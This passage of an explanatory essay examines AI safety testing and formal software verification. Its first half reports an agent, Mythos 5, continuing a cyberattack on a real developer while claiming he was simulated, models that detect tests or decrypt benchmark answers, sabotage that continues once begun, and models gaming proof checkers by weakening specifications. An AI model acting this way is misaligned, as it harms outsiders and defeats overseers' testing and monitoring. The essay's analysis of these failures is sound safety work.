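In October AISI published a study of why the attack had happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the run from just before the model submitted its malicious change. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. For each version, they let the model carry on in some runs, with another AI system simulating the internet to prevent real harm. In other runs they stopped and asked the model about the situation.

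After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task, the edits made no difference. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Anthropic's own replays gave similar results. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the developers were real.

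This is direct evidence against judging a model's conduct by its answers. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a benchmark that described the situation and asked whether an attack would be acceptable. Five of the other six models in this part of the study also frequently attacked when, by their own answers, doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in three cases: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

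Mythos 5 often justified its conduct by arguing that the developer was part of the exercise. For example, it concluded that the developer must be a planted character because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers keep. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They acknowledge that they have no access to the training process and that their evidence for this cause is indirect. It is also unclear whether the bad reasoning caused the attack.

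### Did newer models improve, or recognise the test?

The researchers next wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a chance to attack someone outside the exercise, and ran eight models on them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
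|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

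GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might well attack if the attack were easier or the model were more capable. Opus 5.5's record of no attacks is better evidence of restraint. By the rule of three, however, its true attack rate on similar exercises could still be as high as 1%. It could be as high as 3% if repeated runs of the same exercise always have the same outcome, because there were only 100 different exercises.

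Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that the company thinks improved training may have contributed. AISI isn't convinced that training explains the improvement. Mythos 5's output mentioned a possible test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. The newer models' output mentioned one much more often, so they may have behaved well because they detected the test.

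The attack rate fell from about 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it suspected a test, and was otherwise as inclined to attack as Mythos 5, a rough calculation shows that it would have to suspect a test in more than 99% of runs to produce that drop. That is possible, because a model may have suspicions that it doesn't write down, but it is a lot to assume. Better training probably accounts for some of the change. Customers would want to know how much of the improvement carries over to real work, but that remains unknown.

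GPT-6 Astra presents the reverse problem. In 89% of runs, its output stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may therefore have attacked more readily than it would have in a real setting, so 32% could be too high. The attacks still broke its instructions, and Mythos 5's output had also described real people as simulated while it was attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's output states that nothing is real. They cite OpenAI's finding of such "simulation awareness" in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work. A model that sometimes mistakes real work for a simulation may behave there as it does in tests.

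### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The easiest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor. But according to its system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, further analysis suggests that the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so. A falling count could therefore mean that models notice tests less often or that they mention them less often.

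Mythos 5 hardly ever mentioned an alignment test while working on AISI's exercises, but when the researchers asked it afterwards, it identified alignment testing as at least part of the exercises' purpose 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. The mentions are best read as a measure of what the model considered unprompted, and the answers as a measure of what it could have worked out.

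BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's investigation, lists 11 questions for which the model got the answer from benchmark materials. Most were ordinary leaks, such as a paper that printed the answer. In two runs, however, the model suspected that its question came from a test and tried to find out which one. According to The Decoder, in one of these runs it went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then identified BrowseComp, found the encryption method and the password in published code, and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. When its tools could not open the encrypted file, it found another copy on Hugging Face.

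This barely affected the score. When Anthropic reran the 11 questions with the leaks blocked, the model answered eight of them correctly, and its result fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The episode matters more for safety testing than for measuring ability, because one example is enough to prove that a model can work out from the style of a question that it is being tested, and even which test it is taking. It doesn't show that the model would use this knowledge to fake good behaviour.

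Developers can make tests more realistic, and AISI is working on this, but more realistic tests can also be more dangerous. The most realistic way to test whether an agent will attack strangers on the internet is to give it internet access, which exposes those strangers to a possible attack, as AISI unintentionally demonstrated.

### Hidden ability

Tests for dangerous abilities, such as building weapons or breaking into computers, can miss abilities a model has. The most discussed possible cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A model might have a reason to do this if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions, and evaluation awareness would let it recognize when it was being tested.

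A model can also score below its ability for more ordinary reasons. The test set-up may be weak. GPT-4's success rate on software repairs, for example, varied tenfold depending on the software around it. A grader that checks only whether the task was done also can't distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability, which is partly why AISI disabled the safety filters in its July exercise. Testers can also train a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then rises sharply, the model probably had the ability already.

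Tests can also miss misconduct that appears only when a model starts partway through a task. In a separate study, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Similarly, Mythos 5 almost never abandoned an attack it had begun.

AISI also warns, in an account of its work on sabotage tests, that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Such a model would pass every test that seemed closely watched. Repeating these tests would not expose it, because they would never include the conditions under which it would attempt sabotage. AISI's results do not show that current models reason this way, but the possibility is a reason to vary how closely monitored a test appears to be and how likely misconduct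 seems to succeed.

### When a test exaggerates the danger

Safety tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. Developers worry that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons, and a model's score on written biology questions is one easily measured warning sign. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI help carries over to practical work, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

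Novices benefit much more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, it raised the average score from 0.167 to 0.778. AI helped on every benchmark except one that asked for long answers about virology, where the two groups scored about the same.

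The trials used different people and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that inferring danger from a written test involves two steps. The model must be able to pass on what it knows to a novice, and the novice must then be able to apply it with real cells and equipment. The computer-based trial supports the first step. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence for the second, which may depend on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong.

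The laboratory result does not prove that AI gives no help. If half the people in each of two groups of about 76 had succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested novices, and someone with a year of laboratory experience might gain more because they could act on the advice. The finding of no significant help applies only to the models tested, which are now more than a year old, and developers would have to repeat the trial to extend it to newer ones.

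Written tests are still useful for screening. A model that does badly on them, when testers have seriously tried to bring out its ability, probably can't help a novice much. A model that does well needs a more expensive trial with people. A developer can reasonably restrict the model in the meantime, because too much caution inconveniences legitimate biologists for a few months, whereas too little could contribute to a catastrophe. The developer should describe the restriction as a precaution, not as a finding that the model is dangerous.

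### What tests contribute to a safety case

Safety testing is still useful. AISI learned about a dangerous tendency in Mythos 5 because it ran the exercise. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he thought it should have had dedicated monitoring. A failure like this justifies immediate restrictions, even before anyone knows how common it is. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and it now requires a positive reason for giving an agent internet access.

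Engineers in other industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case sets out the ways harm could occur and gives evidence, including test results, that something would prevent each one. Anthropic published something close to a safety case for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It describes specific pathways to harm and draws on how people use the model, experience with earlier models, test results and monitoring.

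The value of a clean result depends on how likely the tests were to find a problem if there was one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If the tests would catch such a fault 80% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 3.6%. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has questioned how reliably Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview would have caught a problem. The catch rate is hard to estimate because developers have few models with known faults of this kind to try the tests on.

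Other safeguards, such as monitoring, can find what the tests miss. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment in about a dozen ways. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of that part of the system card, the tests found no coherent harmful goals but missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when staff began using the model under monitoring.

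Monitoring adds less protection if the same thing misleads both the model and the monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that one of its monitors would probably not have raised an alarm in an earlier incident, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look legitimate. In July, an alert about unusual traffic leaving through Tor caught Mythos 5. That alert depended on the agent's actions, not its explanation of them. It still came too late to stop the malicious code from reaching a real project, where only a careful human reviewer kept it out. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the year's incidents had one failure in common: "they weren't being monitored."

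Outside review adds another valuable check because the people who write a safety case usually want the product to ship. AISI and Anthropic investigated the July incident separately and disagreed about how to interpret the newer models' improvement. Readers would not have learned of this disagreement from either account alone. AISI is also giving the records to METR for an independent review.

### How developers word their conclusions

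In the first version of its system card for Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". Later that month, it corrected this to "very low" to match a more detailed section of the same document. AISI's incident in July doesn't refute the rating, because AISI had removed safeguards and because risk depends on the severity of harm as well as its frequency. But readers can't tell from the wording what result would have refuted it. Evidence could refute a rating that specified the harms covered, the safeguards assumed and a range for the failure rate.

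Anthropic went further in its April report on Mythos Preview. Redwood Research quotes its conclusion that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk." No test could support that statement if it is taken literally. The more reasonable argument behind it is that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment if the model had been coherently misaligned. The strength of that argument depends on the assessment's catch rate.

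Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the company has also described Mythos Preview as its "best-aligned model" and as the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". Both can be true, because a model that misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time poses five times the expected harm. Reporting both together is good practice, since a buyer who saw only the first would draw the wrong conclusion about the model's risk.

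Careful claims tend to get stronger as people repeat them. In August AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", which allows for harm that nobody found. By October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) stated that "no real-world harm was caused". AISI had investigated further in the meantime and may have had good grounds for the stronger claim, but the post doesn't give them.

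AISI's report on sabotage tests sets a better example. It calls the absence of spontaneous sabotage encouraging but "not sufficient to conclude" that models will never undermine safety work, citing evaluation awareness and the small number of scenarios. A developer could describe Opus 5.5's result in the same way. In 300 runs of 100 simulated hacking exercises, the model never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The true rate of such attempts on similar exercises is probably below 1% to 3%, but the model may have suspected that it was being tested, and it could behave differently on real networks.

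## Does mathematical proof close the gap that tests leave?

When a model passes every safety test, the results put an upper limit on how often it fails, but that limit is never zero. But a programmer can state exactly what an ordinary program must do and then prove that it does so for every possible input. Such proofs used to be rare because they took experts years to write, but AI models now write them and a computer checks the proofs.

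### How one proof covers every input

The race organiser in the first section needed a sorting function that met two requirements. No time in the result could be larger than the one after it, and every time had to appear as often as in the original list. Suppose the function takes the times one by one and inserts each at its proper place in the list it has built so far. The proof then has two steps:

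1. An empty list meets both requirements, because it contains nothing to misplace or lose.
2. If the list so far meets both requirements, inserting another time at its proper place keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of that time.

Repeating the second step extends the result from no runners to one, from one to two, and so on to any number. Mathematicians call this induction. The argument holds whether or not the times differ, so nobody has to think of testing a tie. The proof fails at the second step for the faulty function that dropped repeated times, because inserting a second 58 doesn't add another copy.

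Real programs need far longer proofs, and people make mistakes in long arguments. Programmers therefore write these proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so the person or AI model that writes the proof doesn't have to be reliable.

A proof accepted by the kernel shows that a particular theorem follows from particular definitions and assumptions. How much this helps users depends on what the theorem covers.

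### The case for proving software correct

De Moura, the creator of Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed way of testing. His example is the C compiler that Claude agents built against test suites. "A proof cannot be gamed," he writes, because it covers all inputs. He recommends checking proofs with a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely, and using independently written kernels as a cross-check.

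Proofs can also cover properties that tests rarely reveal. De Moura describes an encryption library whose running time varies slightly with the secret key. Its output is always correct, so it passes every test, but an attacker who times it carefully can learn about the key. A proof that no branch or memory access depends on the key would rule out that leak.

Cost has been the main obstacle to proving software correct. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core of the system, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). It had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than this kind of proof, and users often bear the cost of bugs instead of the developer.

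Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make proofs easy enough to write for mainstream use. Proof writing suits AI models, since a checker rejects their mistakes and they can try again. He expects programmers to stop reading AI-written code one day, as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. He also expects the difficulty to move to the specification, because someone still has to decide whether the proved properties are the ones that matter. He counts this as progress, since writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

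### What the zlib theorem proves

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean with minimal guidance. Zlib is a compression library that countless programs use to make data smaller and later restore it. The new version passed the existing test suite, and Claude then proved its main theorem, which in simplified notation is

decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

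for every compression level and all data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte). The number of possible inputs has about 2.6 billion digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all.

However, a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy the equation, without saving any space. Claude's version does compress data, but this theorem alone doesn't prove it.

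Requiring that the output always be smaller than the input would not fix this, because no program can do that. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two inputs would share an output, and decompression could not restore both. A programmer could instead prove that the output is at most slightly longer than the input. The space the program saves depends on the files people have, and the simplest way to measure it is to compress some of those files.

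Compatibility is easier to specify because the public standard RFC 1950 defines the zlib format. A programmer can prove that the compressor always produces valid data and that the decompressor reads all valid data correctly. The copying functions would fail these requirements. Claude has also proved that Linux's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

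| What a user wants | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Decompression returns the original data | The theorem above, for data under one gibibyte |
| Other programs can read the output | Proof of conformance to RFC 1950, or trials with those programs |
| Damaged or malicious files do no harm | A separate proof about arbitrary input, or tests with hostile files |
| Files become much smaller | Measurements on ordinary files |
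| The program is fast enough | Measurements on real computers |

De Moura calls the size limit an artifact of how the AI built its proof and thinks a human engineer would probably remove it. Until someone does, the guarantee does not cover a two-gigabyte backup.

### Bugs around the proved code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked this version of zlib. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be proved. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. After almost 106 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the proved code.

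It did find two bugs outside the proved code. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. In rare cases the runtime reserved too little memory and then wrote past the end of it. The zlib proof had assumed that the runtime was correct.

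The ordinary C version of zlib has had similar errors in its own code. *zlib security audit by 7asecurity* (James, 2026) lists a serious memory overflow and an infinite loop among the audit's findings. The auditors and the Claude agent used different methods on different code, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it fits an earlier result for the C compiler CompCert, where random testing found bugs in the unproved front end and none in the proved optimisation stages.

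Researchers can reduce the amount of unproved code that a proof depends on. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program in the machine code of ordinary PC processors. Such a proof holds even if the compiler that produced the code was faulty, but it still depends on an accurate description of the processor and the operating system.

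### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest published project of this kind. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from fuzz tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already ran on open-source libraries. Each fuzz test feeds data to one entry point in a library and checks for failures. These tests can show only that no failure has occurred so far, so Claude wrote and then proved theorems that no input up to a set size causes one.

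EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). The proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks. They include a model of how Linux behaves and apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors that run a single thread, contain all the library code they need and have a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover a phone app that runs the same library in several threads on another kind of processor.

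The result is still valuable. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Memory errors can be extremely damaging. De Moura recalls that one, Heartbleed, survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of users. But "a few weeks" is not directly comparable to the 20 person-years for seL4, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, which is much more than never crashing.

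A program that ignores its input and exits at once would also satisfy the no-crash theorem. This hardly matters for an existing library that Claude left unchanged, because people already knew it was useful. It matters more where Claude patched the code first, since a patch can remove a crash by rejecting files that the library should accept. The no-crash proof wouldn't reveal this, but the library's ordinary tests might.

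The theorems also leave out logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. For example, a website can show strangers a user's private messages for years without crashing.

### When the theorem is exactly what people want

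Mathematics has the clearest successes. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the statement it proves fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.

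To know whether the theorem is true, a reader needs to read only that line and the definitions behind it. The theorem is no less true if the 13 million lines are ugly, repetitive or useless for any other purpose. Mathematicians may also want to understand why it is true, and a proof of that length may not help them much.

A theorem can also answer one person's question without answering another's. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows with *n*. A proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 would mean that very large matrices take about *n*^2.25 operations and that no method can do fundamentally better. Doubling *n* would then multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school.

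Such a proof settles the theorists' question. An engineer who wants to multiply matrices with 1,000 rows would still have to measure both the new method and the school method at that size, because the exponent describes only how the work grows. If a new method with this exponent took 10,000 × *n*^2.25 steps and the school method took *n*³, the new one would be faster only for matrices with more than about 215,000 rows.

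### Cheating by changing the theorem

De Moura's claim that nobody can game a proof holds if the theorem is fixed and the checker is sound. Training can encourage a model to get around either condition. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs with proofs and identified two ways to cheat. A model can weaken the specification, for example by dropping the requirement that a sorted list keep all its items, so that a function returning an empty list passes. It can also insert an assumption that the checker accepts without proof.

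The team's remedy is an audit that outranks the checker. The score for an attempt is

*s* = Ω − 1 × (specification changed) − 3 × (result assumed) + 2 × (honest, complete proof)

where Ω, between 0 and 1, is the weighted share of the required facts that the attempt proves. Each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if not. An honest and complete proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial one between 0 and 1. Changing the specification gives at most 0 and assuming the result at most −2, so cheating never beats an honest attempt.

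With this reward, the share of new programs that a model could write and prove rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of proved programs, compared with 71.0% under a simple pass-or-fail reward. On SWE-Proof, which adds formal specifications to issues from SWE-bench Verified, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%.

The SWE-Proof theorems are about a separate Python model of the behaviour that each issue requires, not the project's code. When the agent also had to deliver a patch for the real project, the patch passed the hidden tests for 72.5% of issues, up from 59.6%. Proving every theorem therefore did not guarantee a working patch, although unfair tests may explain some of the remaining failures.

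The checker can also fail. In July 2026 someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics. According to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), Lean's kernel accepted the false proof, as did an independently written checker. Three days later a programmer traced the problem to a bug in the kernel, and de Moura submitted a fix the same day. He commented that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and expected more such cases.

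The false proof relied on code crafted to exploit the bug, so proofs written in good faith are unlikely to have triggered it, but an agent that searches for any way past a checker might. People had a reason to examine this proof because it claimed an astonishing result. A false proof that a routine program is safe would attract far less attention. Kleppmann's claim that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker now looks too confident, although teams can easily recheck old proofs on a corrected kernel.

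### From what people want to what they specify

A valid proof written in good faith can also prove the wrong theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case where researchers asked an AI model to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part can never be true. In logic, an if-then statement counts as true when its "if" part is false, so the translated claim was provable.

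Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report that such errors are common. One agent's Lean statements compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the database Etcd, it returned essentially the model from a published paper about the algorithm that Etcd uses. This formal model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

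People make the same kind of mistake. Livshits, in *The Specification Spectrum*, recommends testing general properties on thousands of random inputs. His example tests a sorting function but checks only that the result is in order. The race organiser's faulty function would pass this check, and proving the property instead of testing it wouldn't help.

De Moura replies that proof makes every assumption explicit, because a wrong assumption leads to a step that nobody can prove. This works when the mistake is in only the specification or only the program. An agent that mistakes tied times for duplicates may make that mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed. But a specification is usually shorter than the program and states its assumptions together, so a reviewer is more likely to notice the mistake there.

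Livshits argues that a complete specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. The specifications in SWE-Proof have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 for DafnyBench's textbook-style programs. The human fixes in METR's maintainer study, which drew on the same benchmark as SWE-Proof, averaged about 17 changed lines. The comparison is rough because the specifications describe more than the change, but it suggests that someone reviewing a small repair might have more to read with a proof than without one.

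*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of the testing library Hypothesis, takes the objection furthest. He distinguishes the properties people care about, the specification, the program and reality, and says that each gap between them causes substantial difficulty. He mainly argues against trying to prove that an AI system is safe in the world. Even a small language model has billions of adjustable numbers, far more than proof tools can usefully handle. A proof about its effects would also need a mathematical model of the world, and someone would have to show that this model was accurate, which he says just moves the problem around.

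One proposal he criticises would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Such a proof would need a specification of "safe for humans", and biologists don't yet know enough to write one. He adds that proved software is useful but doesn't replace work on making general AI safe, because people will build general AI systems anyway.

Hatfield-Dodds's argument is strongest where the specification would have to describe people, biology or society. It is weak where the specification describes numbers and files, and it doesn't count against proving that a compression library works. He says he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods.

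In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that AI has brought proof into the mainstream but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A year earlier he had urged programmers to test as well as verify. A failed proof attempt may mean only that nobody has found the right argument, whereas a single failing test shows that the theorem is false. Tests also run on the real computer, with its actual delays and memory, rather than on a description of one.

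Tests can also check a specification. OpenNET reports that, in the same project as the 123 libraries, Claude wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. That proof would be of little use if the description were wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the remaining 850 or so were known special cases.

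### Do proved components combine safely?

Many bugs appear where two pieces of software meet. De Moura argues that passing tests on each piece reveals nothing about whether they work together, but that if each is proved to meet a shared specification, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction."

Proofs about separate components can be validly combined. Suppose one proof shows that a component turns any input with property P into an output with property Q, and another shows that a second component turns any input with Q into an output with R. Running the first component and then the second must turn any input with P into an output with R, so nobody has to test the pair. But Q must mean exactly the same thing in both proofs.

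A backup program might have a proof that it can restore any file, provided its compressor returns every file unchanged. The zlib theorem guarantees this only for files below one gibibyte, so it doesn't cover a four-gigabyte video. If the programmers tried to prove the combined theorem in Lean, they would get stuck on the missing size condition. They wouldn't discover the problem until a backup failed if they only noted that both parts were "formally verified".

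Components can also interfere with each other without exchanging any data. Two programs may each be proven never to use more than 60% of a computer's memory, yet the computer can still run out of memory when both run at once. To rule this out, someone has to state and prove a limit on their combined memory use.

SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, is an example of a project that falls short of de Moura's condition. Its developers used Lean to prove facts about separate components, called chips. As an Ethereum Foundation review points out, their announcement listed the infrastructure that binds those facts together and the consistency of memory as assumptions, but de Moura's argument depends on these connections.

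Shared specifications are also scarce. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, says that there are too few precise, compatible specifications to build real applications from. It estimates that producing 8 to 10 for core parts of the world's software would take 100 to 120 person-years, about as much work as five or six seL4 proofs. De Moura's claim is therefore a good reason to write such specifications, but it doesn't yet describe most software that has a proof.

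### Where proof removes the problem

Proof works best when people can completely specify what a program should do, and the specification is simpler than the program. Sometimes an older program can serve as the specification. De Moura suggests that a person and AI first write a slow version that is obviously correct, and that AI then write a fast one and prove the two equivalent. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, describes a similar result for a C library that does arithmetic on very large numbers. An agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in the library and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original, so any mistake left in the original would carry over to the faster version.

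| Kind of software | What a proof can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, arithmetic, standard file formats | Almost everything about the results | Speed, and savings on real data |
| A faster version of an existing program | That both versions give the same results | Whether the original was right |
| Libraries that read files from strangers | That no file within set limits causes a crash or memory error | Whether the library reads the files correctly |
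| Medical devices and voting systems | That the software follows its written rules | Whether the rules are right |
| Apps for the public | Particular rules, such as who may read a message | Whether the app is useful, which no specification fully states |

In the first two rows, proof nearly removes the problem that tests leave. In the lower rows, it removes less of it and moves the rest into the specification. That can still be an improvement for a medical device, since doctors and engineers can argue about a written rule more easily than about thousands of lines of code.

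De Moura himself asks who decides what "correct" means. He acknowledges that a specification for a voting system encodes values as well as logic, and that writing it formally doesn't settle disagreements about those values. But he thinks a formal specification makes the values explicit and open to audit, and he suggests that AI could explain it in plain language to people who can't read Lean. The translation errors that Tolmach and Klaus describe are a reason to have experts check such explanations.

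Suppose programmers have proved that a voting system counts every valid ballot exactly once. Somebody still has to decide whether a ballot with a stray pencil mark is valid. One rule may reject more ballots from elderly voters, while another may leave more room for disputes. Publishing the rule before the election lets both parties see what they disagree about. The programmers can then prove that the software follows whichever rule the election authority chooses.

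## What do critics mean when they say verification loses sight of what software is for?

A proof can show that a voting system follows its counting rule, and tests can show that it adds up sample ballots correctly. Critics of verification-first development say that a team that stops there has lost sight of why anyone wanted the software. Their complaint combines four claims:

- Software works only because of facts about the world around it.
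- People find out what they want by using what somebody has built.
- The developers' understanding of a program is part of what they produce.
- A pass or fail leaves out how bad a failure is, what the software costs to run and who bears the harm.

Some of this criticism is about how teams work today, and better checks could answer it. The rest would apply to any specification, however carefully written.

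### Software depends on facts about the world

In the 1990s Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, set out what has to be true for a program to do its job. Zave writes of their 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", that the environment is "the only thing" about requirements, not just the most important one.

Their scheme has three parts. The requirement, *R*, describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. The specification, *S*, describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world, where it reads sensors and sends commands. Domain knowledge, *K*, consists of facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. Developers have a sound design if

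*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that *R* follows logically from *K* and *S* together. Testing or proving that a program meets *S* is only part of the job, because someone also has to find out whether *K* is true.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to rise to a floor and stop there. The software can only switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, so the specification tells it to run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on and then switch the motor off. This works because the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car stops a quarter of an inch too low, which passengers will hardly notice.

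Now suppose the brake wears, so the car rises 14 inches after the motor stops. It ends up 5.75 inches above the floor, and passengers trip on their way out. The software still meets its specification and would pass every test based on it.

Jackson also describes a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No program could do this in an ordinary lift, which can't tell passengers apart, so the customer needs different equipment. Jackson states the general point in his 1995 book, *Software Requirements & Specifications*: "The problem is in the application domain. The machine is the solution" (quoted in Verhoeff, 2003, *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*).

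### The landing at Warsaw

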